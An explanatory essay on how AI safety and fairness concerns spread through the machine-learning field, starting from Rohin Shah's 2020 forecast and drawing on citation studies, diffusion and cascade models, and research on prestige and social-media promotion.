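# How Safety and Fairness Concerns Spread from Prominent Researchers to the Machine-Learning Community

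## The claim about how concerns spread, and how uptake is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules. It underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have put more effort into the safety and fairness of the systems they build. AI safety research aims to prevent unintended or catastrophic harm from AI systems. Fairness research measures unjust differences in how systems treat groups or individuals, and looks for ways to reduce them. In 2020, the safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed that concerns like these spread when something striking first persuades prominent researchers, whose view then reaches the rest of the field within a few years.

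Shah made this claim in a few sentences, in passing, while making a forecast, but it matters in practice. If it is right, people who want the field to take a risk seriously should focus on persuading a small number of well-known researchers. That would achieve much less if prominent people mostly join changes that were coming anyway.

### Shah's forecast

At the time, Shah worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He also wrote a newsletter on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. (He later moved to Google DeepMind, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, lists him there.) The forecast came from *Competition*, a contest that the research organisation Ought ran on the discussion forum LessWrong in July 2020. Ought wanted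 to learn whether a crowd could do some of an expert's thinking. Shah spent about 30 minutes on a first probability distribution, his prior. Readers then posted evidence and arguments, and tried to predict his posterior, the revised distribution he would reach after reading them.

The question was when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Shah chose the question because he thought any realistic plan for deploying a powerful system safely needs prestigious researchers to more or less agree that the risk in question is real. A safer technique usually has some drawback, which safety researchers call the alignment tax. A company's decision-makers will accept that drawback only if they believe they have to, and they take their views on such matters from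 the senior researchers around them. Governments considering regulation will probably defer to prestigious experts as well. The forecast was about agreement, and for that purpose Shah assumed the risk was real.

To make the question answerable he imagined talking every year to 2,000 people: the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. After each conversation he would answer yes or no three times:

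1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

The forecast comes true in the first year when at least half of the people who pass the first test also pass the other two. The second test requires more than a general feeling that AI might be dangerous. In 2020, Shah would have looked for some understanding of reward gaming (a system scores well on its stated objective in ways its designers did not want), instrumental convergence (systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival), and why it is difficult for a machine to learn human values.

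In Shah's model, the majority comes about in two steps. First, a warning shot, meaning a visible failure or demonstration that makes a risk hard to dismiss, makes safety concerns more prominent, especially among influential researchers. An excellent paper, or a series of such papers or warning shots, could do the same. The concern then spreads through the general AI community over the next few years. Shah thought this could happen quickly and gave two examples: the fairly large effects of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the speed at which fairness and bias had become mainstream. He acknowledged that this was "fewer examples than I'd like". On this basis, he guessed that consensus would take 1 to 10 years from the first warning shot.

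Shah calculated the rest of the prior from rough guesses. His median estimate for roughly human-level machine reasoning was 20 years away, with warning shots a few years earlier, so his median for the majority was also about 20 years. He gave a 25% chance that the majority would never form, made up of 10% for no significant warning shot before superintelligence and 15% for too few people changing their minds or paying attention. He gave another 10% to dates after 2100.

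After reading the thread, Shah raised the probability that the majority already existed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Part of the first change was a correction, since he said he had meant to write 1% and that 0.1% was far too confident. The changes left him less certain about the timing, but he kept the two-step account.

### What the other forecasters said

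One commenter suggested that the outcome might depend more on emotion and social pressure than on reasoned judgement, and used the term "belief cascades". The commenter compared this to office closures early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence for closing had been available for some time, but employers closed in a rush once staying open looked out of step. Researchers might likewise change their minds about safety sooner than expected and for odd reasons. Shah replied that he had already allowed for this. He had never pictured percolation as reasoned discussion, and imagined compelling demonstrations that might have little to do with the real grounds for worry. This is a significant concession, because if people follow earlier adopters rather than their own evidence, as they do in a cascade, fast spread is almost no evidence of whether the concern is sound.

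Ethan Perez, whose prediction of the posterior won the accuracy prize, made what I think is the strongest point against the idea of one field with one set of leaders.

In Perez's experience, agreement with safety concerns varied by subfield. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, were often receptive, and many at DeepMind and OpenAI agreed with the concerns. Researchers working on language had almost no understanding of them. Perez looked through the 100 most cited language researchers on Google Scholar and recognised one as probably sympathetic, and he found much the same in computer vision. Recognising names is no substitute for a survey, but Shah called the point important and new to him, and it lowered his probabilities for the next five to ten years. The line between the two groups has since blurred, because developers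 now train language models with reinforcement learning as well. The difference Perez saw could weaken the two-step account, because prominence in one subfield may carry little influence in another, and the receptive researchers may have agreed because they met the problem in their own experiments.

A more technical disagreement was about the shape of the curve. One forecaster expected a roughly constant chance each year, as if the change would come from independent jolts such as a keynote on safety at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, or a spectacular failure of YouTube's recommendations. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of reaching a majority within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which climbs fastest at the start. Shah disagreed because consensus takes time to build. His curve would stay near zero during the build-up and then climb. His account is partly testable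 because it predicts a lag between the trigger and the wider field's response, whereas a jolt that reaches everybody at once need not produce one.

The same forecaster also wondered whether prominent researchers know more about safety simply because people keep asking them about it. Shah gave this possibility little weight in his forecast. It matters more for the question of whether prominent researchers cause concerns to spread, because it would mean they could be ahead of their colleagues without having led them.

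### The two examples

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, with authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. Shah said in the thread that the book felt like the first real attempt to communicate with the AI community. The 2016 paper recast part of the worry about such machines as ordinary research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking things over on the way to its goal. The paper is a convenient test of the two-step account because it is a trigger with a known date. One can check who cited it afterwards, whether they worked on its problems, and whether they were doing so before it appeared.

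Fairness research starts from the observation that a system trained on past decisions can reproduce the prejudices in them. For example, a model trained on a bank's old loan records might turn down creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another, although nobody designed it to. Researchers define such differences mathematically, measure them in working systems, and alter the data or the training to reduce them. By 2018 the subject had its own conference, now called FAccT. Shah pointed only to how fast this happened and named no paper or event that set it off, so the trigger still has to be found, though the outcome is fairly clear.

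Fast uptake of fairness concerns is weak evidence that safety concerns would spread equally fast, because the two differ. An unfair loan model harms identifiable people today, and newspapers, courts and regulators can take an interest, whereas much of the safety worry is about systems that did not exist in 2016.

### Four levels of uptake

"Fairly large effects" and "mainstream" could mean several things. It helps to separate four levels of uptake, each of which needs its own evidence:

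- Mention: researchers cite work on the concern, or bring it up in a talk or an introduction. Counts of citations and keywords are enough to establish this.
- Research: people make the concern the main question of their own work. Here somebody has to read or classify the papers by content, and it helps to know whether the authors come back for a second one.
- Agreement: researchers believe the concern is real and important. The only way to find out is to ask a representative sample, in the same precise words each time.
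- Changed practice: people build, test, review or release systems differently because of the concern. Conference rules and company procedures are evidence of this, provided one can compare them with what went before and check that people follow them.

These do not have to happen in order. A conference can require a paragraph on social impact from authors who have no interest in the subject, and a researcher can fully agree with a warning and change nothing. Agreement is particularly hard to measure. In the Ought thread, a commenter pointed out that Shah's third test depends on what "build superintelligent AGI" means. If it covers foundational theory, almost nobody will agree to wait, but if it means finishing the last phase of training, well over half might agree already. Shah meant something like the latter. People can also agree with a concern without understanding it. *Why do Experts Disagree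 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

Shah forecasts a demanding kind of agreement, but his two examples appear to be cases of mention and research. A field can take up a subject within three years and still need much longer to accept that it should hold back a technology because of it, so his guess of 1 to 10 years may be based on the speed of an easier kind of change.

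### What a citation is worth

Citations are the easiest evidence of uptake to collect, but they are also easy to read too much into. *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) drew 465 citations from a large collection of computational linguistics papers, and an expert sorted them into four classes. Two classes were for incidental citations, where the citing paper only lists the earlier work as related or compares results with it. The other two were for important citations, where the citing paper uses or extends the earlier work. Only 14.6% of the citations were important. Experts drew this distinction consistently, with two experts agreeing on 93.9% of the citations they both labelled.

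If that rate held generally, a paper with 1,000 citations would have contributed to about 146 later pieces of work. It may not, because the sample is small and computational linguistics papers often contain a method or tool that others can reuse. A paper that sets out a research agenda offers less to reuse and more to mention in an introduction, so its rate could well be lower. Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a program to classify citations, using clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the earlier work and in which sections. At a setting that identified 90% of the important citations, about 65% of those it flagged were important. That is accurate enough to compare papers, but not to give an exact count for any one of them.

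Surveying citing authors gives a somewhat more favorable picture of famous papers. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 authors from many disciplines about 17,154 of their own references, and they rated 54% as having minor or very minor influence on their work. But the estimated chance of major influence rose from 6.2% for a reference with a single citation to 15.6% at 1,000 citations and 20.6% at 10,000, so citations to well-known papers should not be dismissed as purely ceremonial. In an experiment within the same survey, some respondents saw a reference's citation count before judging its quality and others did not. Seeing the counts lowered respondents' opinion of the less cited half. Citation counts therefore affect the reputations they are used to measure, which makes it harder to test the claim that prominence produces uptake.

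The total also depends on the database. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020), in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, pooled about three million citations to highly cited documents from 2006. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar had 88% of the pooled citations, Scopus 61% and Web of Science 48%. Switching from Web of Science to Google Scholar can therefore nearly double a paper's count with no new citations. The choice of database matters especially in machine learning, because so much of the work circulates as preprints and conference papers, which the databases treat differently. Newer databases also disagree. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of 120,323 papers on transport, OpenAlex and Crossref gave exactly the same count for only about a quarter of the papers.

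A claim about timing depends more on yearly citation figures than on totals, but the yearly figures are less reliable. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) examines a Google Scholar profile whose yearly histories can lack whole years even where a paper has a cumulative total. The study does not reconstruct the missing years from the totals, because the two may have been collected on different dates. A dip or jump in one year of such a series could result from missing data.

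A further problem with citations from the last few years is that language models now help to write reference lists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. Researchers who rely on such tools will therefore add to the counts of papers that are already famous. Models also invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that cite nonexistent work, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 such papers among those NeurIPS accepted in 2025, or about 1%. Nobody can have read the nonexistent work, and it is unknown how many real papers are also cited by people who have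 not read them.

### Counting papers in a growing field

Counting papers on a subject measures research more directly than counting citations does, but the usual method is a keyword search, and the keywords for safety and fairness are unreliable. "Alignment" also names a step in comparing DNA sequences and another in machine translation. "Bias" is a standard term in statistics and a component of a neural network. "Fairness" appears in work on sharing network capacity, and "safety" in work on factory robots. A search can also miss relevant papers, since a paper on badly specified rewards may never use the word "safety".

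If a search finds 40% of the relevant papers every year, and few irrelevant ones, each yearly count will be too low but the growth rate will be roughly right. The growth rate becomes misleading when the share of papers found changes. Suppose a term becomes fashionable and researchers start using it for work they used to describe in other words, so that the search now finds 80%. The topic will seem to have doubled even though nobody has changed what they work on. This kind of shift is to be expected after prominent people endorse a term, so the error is likely to be largest in the period when uptake is of most interest.

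Then there is the growth of machine learning as a whole. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. In a field that expands this much almost every topic grows, including the ones that are losing ground. An invented example shows the size of the effect:

| | Year 1 | Year 6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the field | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 times |
| Papers on the topic | 20 | 200 | 10 times |
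| The topic's share | 1% | 2% | 2 times |

If a topic grows from 20 papers in a field of 2,000 to 200 in a field of 10,000, the number of papers has grown tenfold, but it would have reached 100 just by keeping pace with the field. Only the other 100 need to be explained by persuasion or something else. The topic's share of the field has doubled, which is a real change in priorities, though 98% of papers are still about other things. The right measure depends on the question. Two hundred papers may be plenty to sustain a conference and train students, whatever their share, but a claim that the topic has become mainstream should be based on its share.

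### Other explanations for the same rise

If the measurements are accurate and uptake did rise after prominent researchers spoke out, that order of events fits the two-step account and at least four other explanations.

An outside event may have influenced prominent researchers and other researchers directly. Shah's account also allows for events, since a warning shot is one of his triggers, but in his account the event moves prominent researchers, who then move the others. If both groups respond within the same few months, with no lag, direct influence looks more plausible.

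Researchers may also take up a problem because solving it makes their systems work. Perez's observation about reinforcement learning fits this explanation well, since people who train systems on rewards run into reward gaming whether or not a prominent researcher has warned them about it. If this explanation is right, researchers will tend to take up problems that get in the way of building systems and neglect those that don't, even when the same prominent authors recommended both in the same paper.

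Newcomers can raise the share of a field that is concerned even if no one changes their mind. If 1,000 newcomers, 50% of whom are concerned, join 1,000 established researchers, 10% of whom are, the share rises from 10% to 30%. One forecaster in the Ought thread suggested that younger researchers were more likely to have safety concerns, a consideration that Shah said was new to him. Separating this effect from persuasion requires following the same individuals over time, or at least comparing people who entered the field in different years.

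The hardest explanation to rule out is a common cause. Rapid progress in AI might alarm a famous professor and a doctoral student in the same week. If the professor gives an interview and the student only tells a friend, the public record will show the prominent person moving first and the field following, as the two-step account predicts. More careful dating will not settle this, because nobody recorded when the student's view changed. The most useful evidence would come from subfields or institutions whose leading figures took up a concern at different times despite seeing the same progress. If uptake in each group followed its own leaders, their prominence probably contributed to the spread.

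## How prominent people can move a research field's attention

When a famous researcher takes up a concern, some colleagues may hear of it for the first time. Others may already know about it but have wanted others to join them before they risked time or reputation on it. Still others may take the researcher's judgement as evidence that the concern is sound. Social scientists have a standard model for each process. The models come from work on household goods, riots and fads, but they apply fairly easily to a research field. Their predictions differ on how fast uptake should grow and how much depends on the person who moves first.

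### Outside influence and imitation

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the earliest of these models in 1969, to forecast sales of new consumer goods. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share of people still to adopt. Each of them adopts at a rate made up of two parts. Outside influence, p, is the same however many others have adopted. For a research concern it would include newspaper stories, court cases and keynote talks. Imitation, qF, is zero at the start and grows as adopters become more common. If nobody has adopted at time zero, the solution is

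F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The table gives the share of adopters in two invented fields. In the first, people mostly copy each other. In the second, they respond only to outside influence, which is ten times as strong as in the first.

| Year | Mostly imitation (p = 0.02, q = 0.5) | Outside influence only (p = 0.2, q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 7% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 45% |
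| 4 | 21% | 55% |
| 5 | 32% | 63% |
| 6 | 45% | 70% |
| 8 | 71% | 80% |
| 10 | 87% | 86% |

The two fields look the same at year ten but differ in the early years. With outside influence alone, adoption grows most in the first year and less in each later year. Where imitation dominates, adoption grows slowly for two or three years and fastest a little after year six, when nearly half have adopted. Shah and another forecaster disagreed about much the same thing in the Ought thread.

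Suppose that, in this model, a prominent person's keynote talk converts 5% of the imitating field overnight. Without the talk, the field would have taken about 1.7 years to reach 5%, and the curve is the same from there, so the halfway point arrives after 4.7 years instead of 6.3. Permanently doubling outside influence brings the halfway point to 5.0 years, and doubling imitation brings it to 3.9. With these numbers, at least, a prominent person achieves less by announcing the concern than by making it easier to pass on, such as with a shared vocabulary or a list of problems that a student can start on.

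The model is seriously limited as a test of influence because it treats all adopters alike and can't represent one person having more influence than another. An S-shaped curve also doesn't prove imitation. If researchers decide independently, and most happen to adopt around the same date with a few earlier and a few later, the running total of adopters is S-shaped too.

### Thresholds

People also differ in how many others must join in before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as the example. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group that must already have joined for the benefits of joining to begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter called people with a threshold of zero "instigators" because they will riot alone. People who would not riot under any circumstances have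 a threshold of 100%.

Suppose the 100 people in a crowd have thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the instigator. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who interviewed both crowds beforehand would find almost no difference in attitudes, even though 100 people would riot in one and only one person in the other.

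The calculation works for any mix of thresholds. If a share r of the group has joined, the next round brings the total to the share whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when a round adds no one, which happens at 1% in the altered crowd.

In a research field, the threshold might depend on practical matters. A doctoral student who believes a topic is important may still wait until there are people to review the papers, workshops to present them at and employers who will hire someone with that thesis. A tenured professor needs less of this, so well-established researchers are natural instigators. Prominence may also give a person's participation more weight. Suppose onlookers in the altered crowd count a famous instigator as two ordinary people. Then both people with a threshold of two join, which is enough for the person with a threshold of three to join, and the whole crowd riots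 after all.

This is the strongest theoretical case for concentrating on a few well-known people, but it depends heavily on the next-lowest threshold. If that threshold had been 20, a famous instigator who counted double would have drawn in no one else. In the original crowd, the unknown person with a threshold of one mattered as much as the instigator, though a history of the riot would probably not mention them. In the model, two groups with nearly identical private opinions can also differ greatly in uptake, so a large difference in uptake between subfields need not reflect a large difference in belief.

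### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

People in Bass's model copy others, while those in Granovetter's weigh drawbacks that depend on how many others are acting. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) models people who care only about being right. It gives a formal account of the "belief cascades" that a commenter raised with Shah.

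Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to take up a concern that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a small experiment, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers decided but not their evidence.

The first researcher has only their own signal and follows it. The second can work out that signal from the first one's decision. If the second researcher's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and the second researcher tosses a coin.

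Now suppose both have taken up the concern, and the third researcher's signal is negative. If the concern is sound, the chance that the first two both adopt is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If it is unsound, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Two adoptions therefore make it 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75%, likely that the concern is sound. The third researcher has to combine this with the negative signal, which has a 30% chance of appearing if the concern is sound and a 70% chance if it isn't:

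(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 57%

Taking up the concern is still the better bet, so the third researcher does so despite a negative signal. Because a positive signal would have led to the same decision, the fourth researcher learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same calculation, as does everyone after that. The cascade begins with the third researcher, although no one in it has made a mistake.

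Two rejections start a cascade in the other direction. If the first two researchers make opposite decisions, these cancel out and the third starts afresh. That happens with only 21% of pairs, so the chance that no cascade has begun after six people is under 1%. When each researcher's own signal is right 70% of the time, a thousand researchers in a cascade agree on the right answer 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one researcher deciding alone would be right. If they pooled their signals, they would almost never be wrong.

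*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and colleagues, 2021), adds the case that matters most for prominence, that of a "fashion leader" whom others believe to be better informed. Suppose the first researcher's signal is right 71% of the time, everybody else's is right 70% of the time, and everybody knows this. If their signals conflict, the second researcher now defers to the first instead of tossing a coin, and so do all the rest. The entire field then relies on one signal and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without a leader. Following such a leader helps the field only if the leader is right more than 75% of the time. As an old remedy, the review mentions the Talmud's account that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority.

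Cascades are also easy to break. If someone publishes one negative result of the same 70% quality, everyone's estimate of the chance that the concern is sound falls from 75% to 57%. A researcher whose own signal is also negative will then put the chance at 36% and decline to adopt the concern, however many people already have. The 1992 paper contrasts cascades with conformity that comes from penalties for deviants, a preference for conforming, or the practical benefits of doing what others do. These kinds of conformity grow stronger as more people join. They are common in research, since a popular topic offers more jobs, collaborators and sympathetic reviewers. If a field sticks with a concern after bad news, that counts against a pure cascade, but researchers may be doing it for their careers rather than because they have weighed the evidence.

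The cascade model seems a poor fit for technical research that people do over years with open experiments. Its most important assumption is that people see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them, and researchers publish their evidence. When everyone can see the earlier signals as well as the decisions, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer. Cascades also need a choice between a few distinct options, but researchers can devote 10% or 15% of their time to a topic, and the amount they choose reveals a little of their private opinion. The model fits much better where researchers endorse a statement, add a citation or repeat a worry in an introduction, because those acts take little effort, are all-or-nothing, and are visible without the reasons behind them.

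### Prestige, prizes and star scientists

None of this establishes that prominence moves real research fields, or by how much. The study closest in subject matter, *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018), traced one way a topic spreads between computer science departments, through the hiring of someone who already works on it. The study used employment histories for 5,032 faculty at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant computer science doctorates, and publication records for 2,583 of those faculty. It followed five topics: deep learning, topic modeling, incremental computation, quantum computing and mechanism design.

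Departments took up one of these topics for the first time in 241 cases. In 88 of them, or 37%, the first person to publish on the topic was a new arrival who had already worked on it. In 81% of those 88 cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one, largely because nearly all academic hiring runs in that direction. Only 12% of the faculty worked somewhere more prestigious than the university that had trained them, and 18 departments had trained half of everyone in the data.

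Some new arrivals would be first on a topic by chance, so Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles among all the papers many times to estimate how often. For four of the topics, hiring accounted for 32% to 48% of adoptions, compared with the 20% to 23% expected by chance. For deep learning, the figures were nearly equal, at 35% and 34%. The researchers warn that gaps in the data could have hidden an effect. They also suggest that deep learning was so popular that existing staff took it up without waiting for a new colleague. That second possibility matters for safety and fairness, which grew during the same boom, because people in such a fast-moving field may start on a new subject after just reading about it.

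Morgan and colleagues then simulated the spread of an idea along the hiring network. A department that had the idea got one chance to pass it along each link to a department that had hired its graduates. Ideas that were hard to pass on spread much further if they started at a prestigious university, while ideas that were easy to pass on spread widely from most starting points. Letting ideas occasionally jump at random between unconnected departments did little to reduce the advantage of prestigious universities. That advantage is partly built into the simulation, because the prestige measure reflects how well a department places its graduates, and the simulated ideas travel along those same placements. Still, the simulation suggests that a famous origin helps most when an idea would otherwise spread poorly.

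Coauthorship gives prestigious researchers another advantage. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026) found, in data on 5,670 computer science faculty at 178 American departments, that people at top-ranked departments tend to sit near the center of the coauthor network. In simulations, adding one collaboration between a doctoral student and a researcher at a top-ranked institution moved the student closer to the center and improved the predicted rank of the student's first faculty job. The study did not trace ideas through the network, so it is only evidence that prestigious researchers are well placed to spread them.

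Researchers can use prizes to study what happens when a topic suddenly gains prestige. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that were not linked to a prize. In each of the ten years before the prize, the matched topics had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers.

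The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the comparison topics in the year after the prize. After five years they were 17% to 30% larger, depending on the measure. After ten years they had 40% more papers, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more stars, meaning scientists among the 5% most cited in their discipline. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time, so much of the growth came from people choosing a first subject rather than from established scientists switching topics. Funding did not obviously explain the difference, since it stayed flat after the prize in a subset of 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

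Jin and colleagues call this only an association. Prize committees don't choose at random, and part of their job is to recognise work that is about to matter. Two topics can grow identically for ten years while insiders already know that only one of them has just had a breakthrough. Growth was largest after prizes for recent work, which could be because prizes attract people to new subjects or because committees are good at spotting subjects that are about to grow quickly. Results also varied a lot between topics, and only about 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own comparison group.

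The strongest causal evidence in this literature comes from scientists' deaths, because nobody in the field chooses when they happen. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's view that new truths win because their opponents die. The economists identified 3,076 narrow subfields around the dead scientists' last papers and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

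After a star's death, the number of papers by former coauthors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the coauthors' decline within five years. The total barely changed, and its estimated rise of about 5% could have been chance. The growth came from scientists who had worked in other fields. They addressed the subfield's central questions but mostly cited literature from outside it. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by almost 40%.

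Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. The stars had apparently not been blocking newcomers through control of grants or journals, since very few of them controlled either. But fewer outsiders came in where a star's surviving collaborators did control funding or publication.

So a prominent person can hold a subject together while keeping other approaches out, and the two effects roughly cancel in the number of papers. Judging these stars' influence by the size of their subfields would therefore miss almost all of it. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, and machine learning differs from biomedicine in many ways, including its large company laboratories and rapid turnover of topics. But the finding is a reason to ask which questions a field pursues under its leading figures,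 as well as how many papers it produces.

### Papers promoted online

People in machine learning can now also become prominent by sharing papers on social media. So many papers appear each week that researchers rely on a few accounts to choose what to read. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied the two accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that met their criteria for an influencer: a large audience, regular posts about newly released papers, and little self-promotion. AK and Aran Komatsuzaki run the accounts, and half of the papers they shared had come out within the previous 24 hours.

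Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with one that neither account had shared. They matched the papers on year, publication venue, number of authors, and how often other researchers had cited those authors. They also matched them on subject, using a language model's representation of the title and abstract. This left 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their counterparts. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

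The two men may simply pick better papers. To account for this, Weissburg and colleagues used conference reviewers' scores, which were available for 939 pairs. Hidden quality should raise both review scores and citations, while sharing a paper should raise only citations. They therefore subtracted the shared papers' advantage in review scores from their advantage in citations and attributed the remainder to sharing. Before this adjustment, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than an unshared one to be in the top half by citations, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced the estimates, but all of them stayed above zero.

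This correction is sensible, but it accounts only for qualities that reviewers can see and care about. A paper may also attract citations because it comes with working code, the model it describes is free to download, or its subject is popular that month. An experienced curator will notice all of these within a day, but a reviewer may give no credit for any of them.

Randomized trials avoid the problem, and they show a much smaller effect. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that 11 life scientists ran on their own Twitter accounts, which had an average of about 15,000 followers each when it began. At most once a month, each scientist received five new papers from one journal, posted about one chosen at random, and did not post about the other four. Each did this ten times between December 2018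 and April 2020, which gave 110 promoted papers and 440 controls.

On the day of the posts, readers downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the promoted papers had 105% more tweets, but only 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, and neither citation difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues conclude that widely shared papers get more citations mainly because "good papers are good".

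Other trials had similar results. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* followed 177 articles, and after two years the promoted ones had slightly fewer citations than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial of 162 articles in which promotion raised a standard online attention score, but the median citation count after a year was one in both groups. Branch and colleagues describe earlier trials with positive results. In the largest, promoted heart-research articles received 12% more citations, but they were also free to read for 24 hours. Another found a very large effect, which an outside reanalysis disputed.

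A careful comparison of thousands of matched pairs can find a large effect where randomized trials find little or none, because the matching can miss qualities that affect both which papers get shared and how often they are cited. Suppose half of all papers have some appeal that no database records. Appealing papers get 30 citations and the others get 10, whether or not anyone shares them. If a curator tends to choose appealing papers, they might make up three-quarters of the shared papers but only a quarter of the matched controls. The shared papers will then average 25 citations and the controls 15, even though sharing has no effect. Collecting more pairs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. If the curator instead chooses papers at random, half of each group will be appealing and both groups will average 20.

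A study of ecology papers hints at this kind of selection. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found that, among 1,599 articles, those with more tweets had more citations, but the number of followers the tweets could have reached made no significant difference. If exposure were causing the citations, audience size should have mattered.

The disagreement may also be partly due to the small size of the trial by Branch and colleagues. They calculate that detecting a true increase of 12% in Google Scholar citations would have required at least 330 promoted papers, so a modest benefit remains quite possible. But the trial's size cannot explain the whole gap. Judging by their figures, a difference of around 20% would have been significant, and the medians in the machine-learning study differ by 71% for one account and 158% for the other.

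The two studies also tested different kinds of sharing. Machine-learning researchers read the curators to keep up with their subject, so a curator's post might well have a larger effect than a life scientist's monthly mention of one paper to a mixed audience of colleagues and members of the public. Much of the gap Weissburg and colleagues found probably reflects good selection, and the part due to sharing is probably real but a good deal smaller than the raw medians suggest. A direct test would take little effort. The curators could list twice as many papers as they mean to post and toss a coin to decide whether to post each one.

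Counting the citations that follow a famous person's endorsement therefore overstates the endorsement's effect, by an unknown and possibly large amount. Even when an endorsement does increase citations, that only shows that more papers mention the work. None of these trials measured whether anyone changed their research.

### What the models predict for safety and fairness

If outside influence leads researchers to take up a topic, the first to do so should be scattered across the field, with no particular connection to each other or to anyone famous. Work on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" should grow fastest soon after June 2016 and then more slowly, unless imitation takes over, in which case growth should be slow for a few years and then accelerate. Fairness has had a steadier supply of outside influence from newspapers, courts and regulators, so researchers should take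 it up early and in many places at once. It would count against this explanation if work on the 2016 paper's problems had been growing at the same rate before the paper appeared, or if fairness research had stayed quiet for a long time despite heavy news coverage.

Under a threshold model, uptake should be less regular. People with the least to lose by acting alone, such as tenured professors and researchers in laboratories that already value the subject, should move first. Uptake should stay low for a while, then jump when a workshop, a conference or a well-funded team makes it obvious that others have joined. For fairness, such a jump might appear around the launch of a dedicated conference in 2018. For safety, subfields with similar opinions could end up with very different levels of uptake. A smooth rise at about the same rate in every subfield, whether or not its members had colleagues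 already working on the subject, would be hard to reconcile with a threshold model.

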